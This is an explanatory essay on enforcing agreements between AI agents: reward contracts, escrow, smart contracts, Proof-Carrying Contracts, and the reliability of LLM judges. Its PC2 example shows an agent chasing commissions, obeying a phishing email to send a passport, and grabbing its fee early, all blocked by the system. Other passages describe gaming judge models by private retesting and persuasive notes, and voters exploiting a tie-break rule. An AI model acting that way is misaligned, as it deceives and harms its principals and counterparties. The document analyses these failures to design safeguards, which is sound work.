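Gifting is a simpler way to move reward. Each agent gets an extra action that transfers some of its own reward to another agent. Gifts are unconditional, so in a one-off game a selfish recipient can keep the gift and still defect.

Other contracts bind agents' actions directly. Hughes and colleagues (2020) gave agents in multi-agent games a protocol for agreeing on a joint action, and Kramár and colleagues did something similar in Diplomacy. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider actions harder to specify and enforce than payments, since an agent must work out what it would agree to for every joint action in every state. A contract that only transfers reward also allows justified breach, much as Sandholm and Lesser's exit penalties do.

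Willis and colleagues propose an even simpler contract, in which agents commit once, before the game, to give each other fixed shares of whatever they earn. The paper calculates the smallest share that makes cooperation each agent's best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is one third. A player that defects against a cooperator keeps two thirds of its own 0 and takes on a third of the other's −3, for a total of −1, the same as it would get by cooperating. In the dataset deal the share is one half, because payment only moves 7 from the buyer to the seller, and the buyer loses nothing by paying only if it receives half of what each side earns.

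An advantage of this scheme over fines is that nobody has to define or detect a breach. But someone must measure what each agent earned, and the buyer could easily understate how much the data was worth to it. Willis and colleagues found that in some larger groups, agents would have to give away almost everything they earned.

### The experiments with learning agents

In 2022, Christoffersen and colleagues tested their contracts in small simulated worlds with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where agents have picked most of them. In Emergency Merge, cars approach a merge along with an ambulance, whose time is worth much more than theirs.

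Agents find such contracts hard to learn by trial and error. They cannot judge a contract's worth until they know how to behave under it, and they get little practice at that while no agents are signing contracts. A training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA) separates the two problems by having agents first practise the game under many contracts and then learn which ones to propose and accept.

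Agents trained this way reached higher total rewards than agents trained with gifting or without contracts, in every combination of game and group size except Harvest with two agents. Two agents may not deplete the apples enough for a contract to matter much.

These results support the theorem less directly than they seem to, because the theorem assumes a rich set of contracts, while the agents had a template with one number left open, such as the payment for each piece of waste removed from the river. The researchers had already worked out which behaviour to reward. Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) have since automated part of that work in *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, with a search for contracts that are both feasible and effective.

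It is also unclear whether a contract tuned on one set of agents would work on others. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a useful check, in which the party offering payments learns its policy and is then tested with new agents, trained from scratch, whose workings it cannot inspect.

### What replaces the reward signal after training

Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot break one of their contracts. The agent can still defect, but the contract deters this with a fine. The agent cannot avoid the fine because the program that calculates every agent's reward also applies the transfer. Their theorem therefore shows what agents would agree to if payments were already perfectly enforced, and leaves open where that enforcement would come from.

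A deployed language-model agent usually has no such program, because its training is over and nothing calculates a reward that a contract could reduce. An agent that had learned to respond to contract terms might well keep doing so out of habit, but a developer who wanted a more ruthless agent could train that habit away.

Agents can transfer money instead of reward, but the money belongs to their principals. Jackson and Wilkie assume that promises to pay are binding, and mention that reputation, a bond held by a third party or the courts could make them so. In experiments on language models, software tends to enforce such promises. For instance, in one version of the board game built by Wyse and colleagues, an agent can promise a partner up to 20 of the points it will receive for finishing, and the game transfers them.

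A fine on the principal can have the same effect as a cut in reward only if someone can collect it without the consent of either the principal or the agent. Otherwise, the fine is just another promise that could be broken. The fine must also exceed everything the principal gains from the breach, including gains that never pass through its account.

The agent's choices must then respond to the principal's losses. An agent told to maximise profit will probably take a fine of 8 into account, but one told to get the data by Friday at any cost may not. In that case the fine still compensates the supplier, and a principal that keeps losing money has a reason to change the instructions or the model. But the principal would make that change only after the breach, and only if it notices what went wrong and expects to use the agent again.

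If both sides of the dataset deal had to deposit their fines in advance, the buyer would deposit 8 and the supplier 5. That would lock up 13 to protect a trade with a surplus of 6, whereas holding the price in escrow locks up only the buyer's 7.

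## Contracts carried out by code, escrow or machine-checked proof

When the price sits in escrow, a person or a program must determine when to release it. A program can do this cheaply enough for deals too small to justify a human escrow agent. Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" for such programs in 1994. His simplest example was the vending machine, which hands over a drink for the right coins and keeps its money in a lockbox that costs more to break than the money is worth. Another was a car bought on credit. If the buyer stops paying, the bank gains control of the electronic keys, and once the buyer makes the final payment, the bank permanently loses access. Even this early design needed exceptions because, as Szabo noted, the program should not disable the car on the freeway.

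Many smart contracts now run on a blockchain, a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers. Each computer runs the contract's code and must get the same result as the others, so neither party can stop or alter the program alone.

In 1996, Ian Grigg was working on how to trade bonds online. A bond may say what happens after a friendly or hostile takeover of the issuer, and no set of database fields could hold every term of that kind. The solution, which Grigg describes in *The Ricardian Contract*, was to keep the legal prose and add tags for the values a program needs, such as amounts and dates. The issuer signs the document and computes a hash from it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Every payment record includes the hash, so the stronger party cannot later rewrite the terms without detection.

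The dataset agents could use this form to state in prose that the records must be fit for a mailing campaign and to tag the price as 7 and the deadline as Friday. The hash would show which terms they had agreed to, but to enforce those terms they would have to link the document to a program that controls the money.

### Escrow and the proof of delivery

Bushansky (2026), in *Smart Contracts Barter and Contract Law Theory*, compares smart contracts to barter, in which both sides hand over their goods at once. Escrow brings the dataset deal close to this, as long as the release of the money depends on evidence that neither side controls. If the money moves only when the buyer confirms delivery, the buyer can deny having received the data and end up with 10 instead of 3. If the supplier's word is enough, the supplier can collect 7 without delivering the data.

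Suppose a program tests the delivered file. It accepts properly cleaned data with probability a and junk with probability b, and junk costs the supplier nothing to produce. Cleaning the data earns the supplier 7a − 4 on average, and sending junk earns 7b. Cleaning is the better choice only if

7(a − b) > 4,

so the test must accept good data at least 57 percentage points more often than junk. A program that only counts duplicate rows would probably fail this standard, because a supplier can easily invent rows that are all different.

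A staked deposit can make up for a weak test. If the supplier also deposits 5 and loses it when the file fails, cleaning earns 12a − 9 and junk earns 12b − 5. The gap between a and b now has to exceed only 33 points. However, an honest supplier loses money on average unless the test accepts its work at least 75% of the time, compared with 57% without the stake. Large stakes with an unreliable test will therefore drive honest suppliers away. A buyer that receives forfeited stakes also has a reason to make good files fail.

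All this stems from what blockchain developers call the oracle problem. A program can read only the records it receives, so it relies on an outside service, an oracle, to report what has happened in the world. A digital signature can prove which service sent a report, but not that the report is true. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a hotel that cancels a room after the booking service has sent a genuine confirmation. In the dataset deal, a program can check that a file arrived on Friday with 10,000 distinct rows, but someone else has to report whether the rows describe real customers.

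### When the code is the whole agreement

The DAO, an investment fund set up in 2016, tried to rely on code alone. Smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain were to run it, with no managers or employees. According to *Avoiding Smart Contract Conflicts Despite Ambiguity* (Foreman, 2020), more than 11,000 people contributed over $150 million and accepted terms under which the code prevailed over any explanation of it. Under another term, quoted by Fortune (2016), no other document could add obligations or guarantees.

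The DAO's code had a flaw in its withdrawal function, which could pay a member several times before it updated the member's balance. ValueTheMarkets' *Remembering The DAO Hack* compares this to a cash machine that dispenses money before recording the transaction. A member with a balance of 100 who triggered ten withdrawals before the update would receive 1,000. An attacker used the flaw to move 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a linked fund. This was about a third of The DAO's ether, according to the AI Incident Database. The linked fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing it for about four weeks.

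Someone writing as the attacker claimed to own the ether legally and said that taking it back would be seizure. Most participants considered the transfer theft. In July 2016, a majority of Ethereum's network adopted a changed version of the blockchain that reversed the transfer. Foreman points out that the transfer could be theft only if something other than the code defined the members' rights, and thinks a smart contract's plain-language explanation will usually bind the parties.

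The computers had executed The DAO's code correctly. Automatic execution removes the risk that a party will refuse to perform, but it carries out drafting errors as reliably as intended terms. The members recovered their money only because the loss was large enough for a whole network to change its rules, and no network would do that for a dispute between two agents over a dataset.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

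An agent might promise much more than payments on a blockchain. In October 2026, Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi proposed PC2, a system that automatically enforces contracts covering other actions, such as booking a room or sending a document. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can act on the outside world only through tools that the contract lists. Each time it uses a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action cannot break the contract. The Airlock carries out the action only if a small program confirms that the proof is valid.

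This division of labour works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The agent can write the proofs itself or get them from another model, and the Airlock does not need to trust either.

In the main example in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa.

| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Clauses, which must hold at every instant | Commit at most 2,000 EUR, including fees; send the passport only to the designated consulate; book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
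| Held by the Airlock | The passport, and an escrow of 300 EUR that is separate from the travel budget |
| Tools | Rate a hotel, book a hotel, download mail, send the passport, settle |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Settlement | The agency receives the 300 EUR without further approval from the family |
| Termination | The family gets the 300 EUR back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

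Each tool comes with a model, a list of every state the tool could lead to. It has to include partial results, errors and anything that might change in the outside world during the action. Let C(s) mean that the state s satisfies the clauses. The agent must prove that, for every state s that fits what it can see and every state s′ that the model allows from s,

if C(s) then C(s′).

It must also prove that the model allows at least one s′. Otherwise, an action the model does not cover would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.

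For the budget clause, the proof is arithmetic. After committing 900 EUR, the agent can commit a further amount q only if 900 + q ≤ 2,000. Bookings of 900, 500 and 500 EUR are therefore acceptable. A conventional safeguard that capped each night at 600 EUR would also protect the budget, but it would reject the 900 EUR booking. PC2 lets the agent choose any plan that stays within the clauses, and change it along the way.

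Charges can arrive after a booking is complete, so the Airlock enters each payment's limit in a ledger before it asks the payment provider to authorise anything. It never removes an entry, even if the request times out. For each payment, this gives

amount charged ≤ limit authorised ≤ amount reserved in the ledger.

The clause keeps the total reserved at or below 2,000 EUR, so the total charged cannot exceed that amount, even after the contract ends. This guarantee depends on the payment provider refusing any charge above the limit.

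In an illustrative session, the agency's agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere because it pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no recorded rating. The agent requests a rating twice, gets a 5 both times, and then books the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8. It then downloads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport to be sent to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to send it, but no valid proof exists because the recipient is not the consulate. It also tries to collect its fee while the visa is pending, and fails again. When the visa is granted, the agent proves that the goal has been met and receives the 300 EUR. The Airlock never had to detect the agent's motives or recognise the email as an attack.

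The hotel ratings come from a model with a prompt, which Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert. No formula determines whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties choose the model and prompt at signing and agree to accept the verdicts as true. The Airlock records each verdict, which stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a better one. But a wrong verdict can make the proof's conclusion wrong, and a hotel could write its description to get a better rating from the model.

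The Airlock also has to act between the agent's requests, because some contracts can fail while the agent does nothing. Suppose an agent rents computers at 2 a minute on a budget of 100, and shutting them down takes up to 5 minutes. If the Airlock checks the bill once a minute, the remaining budget must cover one more minute of waiting and five of shutdown, a total of 12. The Airlock must therefore start the shutdown once the bill passes 88.

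### What the proofs guarantee and what they assume

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract for every sequence of requests and every agent, including agents that are careless, hostile or hijacked by text they have read. Settlement can begin only if the goal has been met, and termination only if an agreed condition for it has occurred. If the contract has a deadline, either settlement or termination begins by then. The researchers also checked their proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

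These guarantees rest on seven assumptions. The table applies them to the travel contract.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker never accepts a proof of a false statement |
| Complete tool models | The model of the booking tool covers everything a booking can do to the records |
| Safe start and control | The Airlock starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and can then always wait, correct a problem or close without breaking them |
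| Correct execution | The Airlock books the hotel and price that the proof was about |
| Faithful records | The ledger and other records remain true of the world while services act on it |
| Adequate clauses | Whenever the records satisfy the clauses, the family has the protection it wanted |
| Isolation | The agent has no other route to the money, the passport or the Airlock's own files |

The approach is attractive mainly because it does not depend on the agent's intentions. The family does not need to know whether the agency's agent is honest, and both sides can verify which software the Airlock is running before they sign. They must instead trust the software, the services it deals with and the wording of the contract.

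The wording is probably the weakest of these, since a machine can enforce terms exactly even if the parties did not think through their consequences when they signed. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match. Similarly, the formal goal of the contract in the table does not require the three nights to be in the same city. The agency can also favour a hotel that pays it commission, as long as the hotel scores 7 and fits the budget. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets back its 300 EUR but not necessarily the money it has committed to hotels, and the agency is not paid for its work.

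The researchers suggest catching such gaps with "formalizer" agents that would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that satisfy the terms but would surprise the parties. They have not tested this idea, and they report no measurements of how often a language model can find the required proofs in time or at what cost. If the model can't find a proof, the action does not run, so an agent under PC2 could keep every clause and still fail to arrange the trip. The system also can't guarantee that a bank completes a transfer once settlement has begun.

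If the agent runs on an outside company's servers, that company sees whatever the agent sees, even though the Airlock controls every tool. The travel contract partly avoids this by hiding the passport's contents from the agent. People outside the contract have less protection, since two parties could use the same system to make a harmful agreement more reliable.

### Agents that read each other's code

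Escrow programs and the Airlock are both intermediaries between the parties. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied an alternative called program equilibrium, which *Proof-Carrying Contracts* cites as related work. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing.

In the dataset deal, both sides could submit the same program, with instructions for each role: "If the other program is identical to this one, perform; otherwise, do not." If they do, the supplier delivers, the buyer pays, and each gets 3. If the buyer submits anything else, the supplier's program does not deliver, and the buyer gets 0 at best. The same holds for the supplier. Neither side gains by switching programs, so mutual performance is an equilibrium of a one-off game, without a fine or a judge.

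Exact matching is fragile, because one extra space in the code would prevent the trade. Language models create a harder problem, because an agent's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights and a private prompt, and there is no simple way to tell from these whether it will pay. A small, readable program that controls the payment would be easier to verify. Each side would still need assurance that the program it read is the one that will run, which usually has to come from special hardware or from someone both sides trust.

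### Systems in use and proposed in 2026

The protocols that agents now use to communicate and pay cover only part of a contract. Sharma (2026) observes in *PACT* that A2A passes tasks between agents, and x402 and AP2 move money, but none of them ties the work to the payment and to proof of completion. *PACT* is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards.

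As a remedy, Sharma proposes a signed record of the parties, the scope, the price, the verification method and who is liable. The buyer's money goes into escrow, and the system releases it to the supplier unless someone proves fraud within a set period. This is cheaper than verifying every delivery, but the buyer has to discover any fault before the period ends. If the supplier's data fails only when the buyer starts its mailing campaign a month later, after the period has ended, the supplier will already have been paid.

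The draft is one individual's experiment, not a standard. *PACT* (2026), the September revision, dropped two features of the July version. One was an auction for awarding tasks, which the revision treats as a separate subject. The other was a type of payment channel that the July version gave no rule for ending.

On June 18, 2026, the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced what they called the first Ricardian contract signed between AI agents. ClawBank sets up companies and bank accounts for agents, and Shodai makes software for agreements. By their account, as reported by Unchained, two incorporated agents negotiated the scope, price, deadline and acceptance terms for a logo. The agents signed through an ordinary e-signature service and linked the document to a Shodai smart contract with a single milestone. ClawBank's founder said the demonstration was unscripted and the agents' only instruction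 was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

If the account is accurate, agents can already complete the steps from proposal to signature and payment. The account is weaker evidence about enforcement, because neither side is reported to have tried to break the agreement. Both agents also appear to have belonged to ClawBank. A better test would pair agents from unconnected companies and give one a reason to deliver a bad logo.

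### Whether code is too rigid

The best-known objection to smart contracts is that they are expensive to adapt. Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, imagines a vendor that has sent poor goods and wants to make amends by giving the customer 60 more days to pay. Under an ordinary contract, the two can agree on this in a phone call. Under a smart contract, they must write a new one unless the original included that option, and they could hardly have planned for every such favour.

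Deliberately vague terms such as "commercially reasonable" are also hard to express in code. Sklaroff cites a lawsuit between two blockchain companies, Ripple and R3. R3 held an option to buy 5 billion units of Ripple's currency at $0.0085 each, which was worth roughly a billion dollars once the price had risen to about $0.20. Ripple argued that R3 had not negotiated their partnership in good faith. The companies had used an ordinary contract, even though R3 publicly promoted smart contracts. Sklaroff thinks Ripple would have been unlikely to accept automatic execution of the option without a full definition of what R3 had to do in return, and no such definition was available.

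Programmers can address this by including terms that are switched off at first, or by letting the main contract call smaller ones that hold alternative terms. The parties can also sign a master agreement in ordinary language to govern many automated transactions, or start from templates. PC2 adds reusable modules that package tools with proofs about how the tools behave. A payment module, for example, can serve contracts with different budgets, although someone must still check that it works safely alongside the other modules.

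Sklaroff answers that building in a way to renegotiate only moves the cost from performance to drafting. That objection is strong when people do the drafting, but weaker for AI agents, which could probably write and sign a replacement contract in seconds. The vendor's extra 60 days would then be easy to arrange, since both sides want it. PC2's experts can also partly handle vague terms, if the parties accept a model's assessment of what is reasonable.

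Easier drafting does not help when a change benefits only one side. Suppose one of the dataset's sources withdraws permission after the buyer has deposited 7, and the data is now worth only 6. The buyer would like to pay 5, but if changes need both signatures, the supplier has no reason to sign because it is already due to receive 7. A clause that let the buyer change the price alone would bring back the temptation that escrow was meant to remove. The parties could instead let an expert named in advance choose a price between 5 and 7 if the data loses value, which keeps the limits in code and leaves the amount to the expert's judgement.

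## Agreements in natural language and who interprets them

An expert that picks a price between 5 and 7 has to apply a standard, such as "a fair reduction for the lost records". Lawyers distinguish standards from rules, which fix in advance what counts as compliance, for example "no more than ten duplicate rows". A standard, such as "reasonable quality", leaves that decision to someone who examines the work afterwards. A program can apply rules easily and consistently, but it can do little with a standard until somebody turns it into rules.

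A contract in natural language can also state its purpose. Suppose the dataset agents write that the buyer needs the records for a postal campaign in March, and the supplier then finds that one source still uses last year's postcodes. No term mentions postcodes, but a supplier that knows the purpose can work out that it should correct them, or at least warn the buyer. A formula that counts duplicate rows would give it no reason to do either.

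A formula may even make the work worse. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a finding by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that rewarding what is easy to measure draws effort away from what is not. Teachers paid by test results spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a supplier that earns a bonus for each duplicate it removes will probably neglect the postcodes.

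### Why contracts have gaps

The theory of incomplete contracts, which Oliver Hart and John Moore helped develop, gives several reasons why contracts leave out terms. The parties may not foresee an event, or may foresee it but find it too much work to describe. They may also both observe something that neither can prove to an outsider. For example, both agents might know that the supplier checked only a few of the addresses, but the escrow program receives only the finished file.

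Rinehart's *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (2025) discusses a model by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry of why even billion-dollar contracts rely on phrases like "best efforts" and "reasonable care". A contract with 10 grades of quality has to distinguish 45 pairs of grades, and one with 20 has to distinguish 190. Language models ought to make drafting cheaper, but each new grade matters in fewer cases, so even a small drafting cost makes a coarse contract the better choice. The cost of proving a breach does not have this effect, because the parties pay it only for the outcome that occurs.

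If drafting costs agents almost nothing, the model predicts more complete contracts. Rinehart doubts they will become fully complete, because there may be limits to how many contingencies anyone can specify, and because a precise term is of little use without evidence that it was breached. Agents may also leave out contingencies they could specify. The negotiators in ContractSim wrote contingency clauses only when the prompt suggested it.

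People leave events out of contracts even when those events would be easy to describe and prove. In *More Is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart note that few contracts had terms for a pandemic in 2020, and they know of no rush to add them since. Their explanation is that a clause becomes a reference point in arguments about events it does not cover. Suppose the dataset contract lowers the price to 5 if a source withdraws and raises it to 9 if the buyer asks for an extra source. If a source then changes its format, making the job harder and the data less useful, the buyer will argue from the lower price and the supplier from the higher one. Without those clauses, they might have settled near 7. In the model, a party puts less effort into its work when it gets less than it feels entitled to. Software agents may not feel entitled to anything, but those that learned to bargain from human text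 could well argue in the same way.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected to the whole theory. They argued that parties who cannot describe an event can still write terms about its payoffs. In a crude version for the dataset deal, both agents would report whether the data is clean. The escrow program would pay the supplier the 7 if both say it is, refund the buyer if both say it isn't, and destroy the money if they disagree. A supplier that sends junk then gets nothing from an honest buyer, and a buyer saves nothing by lying about good data. But the buyer can threaten to report good data as bad unless the supplier hands back 3.

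That threat is a form of renegotiation, which Maskin and Tirole assumed the parties could rule out, as Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. Hart and Moore (1998) replied in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* with a model meant to put the theory on a rigorous footing. The assumption that parties can rule out renegotiation is somewhat more plausible for AI agents than for people, since a program can block all changes to its terms, though it cannot stop a side payment.

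### Terms that nobody wrote

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this theory to the reward functions that designers give AI systems. A reward function is like a contract that specifies what the system earns for each action in each situation, and it is incomplete for much the same reasons. In one of their examples, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't cover vases.

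A person whose contract pays only for moving boxes would still walk around a vase in the way. Courts and custom add implied terms to human contracts, and the person expects to lose money or reputation for breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think a designer could simply list these terms, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need. They conclude that AI systems will have to consult the norms around them, as people do.

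Unlike the robot, a current language model can make a good guess at what most people would say about the vase. But knowing an implied term gives an agent no reason to keep it. Someone still has to decide that the term applied and make the agent pay for the vase. A marketplace could record such decisions as default terms for later contracts. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a legal system that works roughly like this. Its judge models punish only what an existing law forbids, and a lawmaking model periodically reviews the cases that no law covered and may add a new law.

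### When no mechanism reaches the best total

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on what incomplete contracts can achieve between self-interested agents. Their contracts treat some situations alike because the terms cannot tell them apart. Let W*(ω) be the highest total the agents could reach in situation ω. Let W(M, ω) be the total in the best Nash equilibrium under a mechanism M, meaning any permitted set of payments, fines, restrictions or recommendations. The average shortfall is

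Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)].

The theorem is that Δ(M) is greater than zero for every permitted mechanism. Δ(M) is at least p × γ, where p is the probability of the least likely situation and γ is the smallest loss from any suboptimal joint action.

The proof assumes that, whatever the mechanism, there is some chance of a situation in which no best joint action is an equilibrium. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the main question is when it holds. Huang and colleagues give two conditions that are enough for it to hold in a social dilemma. One is that the evidence looks the same whether or not an agent defects. If the supplier can skip the cleaning, save 4 and produce a file that the escrow program cannot distinguish from a clean one, every fine or bonus is the same in both cases, so skipping always gains the supplier 4. The other is that transfers are capped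 below the gain from defecting.

The theorem does not apply if the contract can cover every relevant situation, or if transfers are unlimited and can depend on the right outcome. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they consider complete contracts unrealistic. The May version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* refers to "no realistic mechanism", while the later conference abstract uses the more modest "no common mechanism".

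Their remedy is to build agents that maximise their own payoff plus λ times the total payoff. In the dataset deal, a supplier that could get away with junk would value cleaning the data at 3 + 6λ and delivering junk at 7, so it would clean if λ were above 2/3. However, no value of λ would make the buyer pay after delivery, because payment does not change the total. The parties would still need escrow for the money. The buyer would also have to know the supplier's λ, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones.

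Five language models played prisoner's dilemmas with an extra, hidden choice between high and low effort. Under contracts enforced by code, models told to be selfish cooperated in 82% of games but reached the best total in only about 40%, because they cut back on the effort that the contract could not cover. The shortfall was 60 percentage points, compared with 16 in games without hidden effort. Models told to maximise the group's total almost always reached it, with or without a contract. This is weak evidence about the models' dispositions, since the instruction told them what to aim for, but the selfish models did cut back on hidden effort, as the theory predicts.

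### How a judge's errors affect the dataset deal

A judge who can tell good work from bad, even imperfectly, supplies evidence that a program lacks. Suppose the price of 7 is in escrow and the judge decides whether the data is of reasonable quality. The judge wrongly rejects good work with probability e and wrongly accepts missing or worthless work with probability f. The supplier delivers only if

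7(1 − e) − 4 > 7f, that is, if e + f < 3/7, or about 0.43.

This is the condition for an automatic test from the discussion of escrow, stated in terms of errors. The table shows it for four judges.

| Judge | e | f | Supplier's average profit from cleaning | From sending junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| Harsh | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Lenient | 0.02 | 0.45 | 2.86 | 3.15 |
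| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

Only the careful judge makes cleaning worthwhile for the supplier. The harsh judge almost never accepts junk, but it denies payment for good work so often that the supplier still prefers to send junk. The limit of 3/7 is the supplier's profit as a share of the price. At a price of 5 the limit would fall to 1/5, so a buyer that negotiates a lower price needs a more accurate judge.

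Vague terms make it harder to control quality than to detect junk. Suppose the supplier can save 1 by skipping the last check on the addresses. It will do the check only if that raises its chance of acceptance by more than 1/7, or about 14 percentage points. A judge who easily recognises junk may still accept thorough and slightly careless work at nearly the same rate, since both are arguably "reasonable". The supplier would then deliver the addresses but skip the check.

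Both sides also have a reason to sway the judge. With the careful judge, the supplier will send junk if a covering note can raise the junk's chance of acceptance above about 33%. The relevant f is therefore the error rate on the most persuasive junk the supplier can produce, which may be far higher than the rate on ordinary junk. The buyer can keep a copy of data that the judge rejects, so a misleading complaint that raises e from 0.1 to 0.4 saves the buyer 2.1 on average. But a supplier that expects such complaints will not clean the data.

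### How reliable model judges are

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. Polymarket settles bets through UMA, a service in which someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond. If someone else challenges the outcome within a set period, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it; otherwise it stands. In 2025, people traded over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Token holders voted that this was not a suit, which caused an outcry.

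*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed questions, letting them search only for information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final outcome in 89.6% of cases, and Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so nearly as often. Two older OpenAI models matched it in 78.4% and 71.4% of cases. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three of its runs on 96.1% of questions.

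If the error rate were about 10% for each kind of mistake, e + f would be 0.2, well within the limit for the dataset deal. But as the suit case shows, matching the vote does not prove that an answer is correct. Wen and colleagues do not report how well a judge would do by always choosing the more common outcome. Nor had anyone written evidence specifically to mislead these models.

The models were much worse at predicting disputes. Given only a bet's rules, the best of four models predicted whether the bet would be disputed with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents therefore cannot rely on such a model to find troublesome terms before they sign. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes arise mainly from outside events rather than wording. That seems too strong, because the suit dispute was about the meaning of a word.

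Other studies measure consistency, mostly on tasks other than contracts. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found at least 95.5% agreement between repeated runs with the same model and prompt and randomness set to zero. With more randomness, judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with each other 76% of the time. Some also favoured whichever answer came first, a bias that repeated trials do not remove. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that rewording their instructions without changing the meaning reduced agreement on all four tasks.

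A panel of different models could reduce random errors. If a judge is wrong a quarter of the time in each direction, e + f is 0.5 and the dataset deal fails. If three such judges make independent errors, their majority is wrong about 16% of the time, and e + f falls to 0.31. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), which put 500 questions to three older models 20 times each, offers some support for independence. Each model was inconsistent on between 11% and 50% of the questions, but all three were inconsistent on only 24 questions.

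Panels can also have weaknesses. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found one in a voting system they had built, and fixing it took four lines of code. When eight honest agents split 5 to 3 against a claim, two dishonest agents could vote for it and create a tie, which the published tie-break rule resolved in favour of the claim.

A language model can interpret contract terms consistently and still get their meaning wrong. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in the prompt, but its judgements of what words ordinarily mean still corresponded poorly to people's. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Their objection is weaker when both parties have chosen a model as their judge,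 because they can agree to treat its answer as what they meant by the term.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how people and models graded Thai bar-exam essays. They agreed where the grading rules were explicit. Where the rules were silent, people split between two coherent readings, while the models overwhelmingly adopted the one that most people preferred. This suggests that choosing a model judge may make a vague term more predictable, but a party with a sensible minority reading would lose almost every time.

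### Translating the terms, fixing the judge or appealing to people

Parties can avoid a judge's errors by translating their agreement into formal terms before signing. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, agents agreed on terms in English, and a separate model turned them into Python code that enforced them. The researchers thought the translations were good but did not measure how faithful they were. A mistranslated term affects every case it covers, so both parties need to check the code against what they meant.

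Even a faithful translation into code has drawbacks. If "reasonable quality" becomes "no more than 1% of addresses fail a postal lookup", the supplier has no reason to do better than 1%, or to fix errors the lookup misses. The parties could agree that the English version prevails when the two conflict, but then they would need a judge again. They may also fail to update the code. In a fishing game run by Huang and colleagues, agents often set catch limits well below what the lake could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which their contract was inefficient.

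The parties can instead keep the agreement in natural language and name the exact judge model and prompt when they sign, as Proof-Carrying Contracts does with its experts. This removes disagreement between judges and most of the effect of rewording, and each side can try the judge on sample cases before committing. But a supplier that can run the same model can also test files privately before submitting one. If the judge accepts one junk file in 20, and the supplier tries 20 files whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The supplier then submits only a file that passed. Recording every official verdict does not prevent this, because the record leaves out the private tests. Drawing the judge at random from an agreed list after delivery would make such testing less effective, but would also bring back some disagreement between judges.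 The model's developer might also withdraw it before a dispute arises.

Appeals to people can correct a judge model's mistakes. UMA keeps costs down by calling a vote only when someone challenges an outcome, and charging the loser a fee can discourage hopeless appeals. Suppose a model wrongly rejects clean data 30% of the time (e = 0.3) and wrongly accepts junk 20% of the time (f = 0.2), so that the supplier makes 0.9 on average by cleaning and 1.4 by sending junk. Suppose the supplier can also appeal to a person who is right 90% of the time, and pays a fee of 3 if it loses. An honest supplier whose work the model rejects expects 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 3 = 6 from an appeal. A cheat expects 0.1 × 7 − 0.9 × 3 = −2, so it does not appeal. The option to appeal therefore raises the average profit from cleaning to 2.7 and leaves the profit from junk at 1.4.

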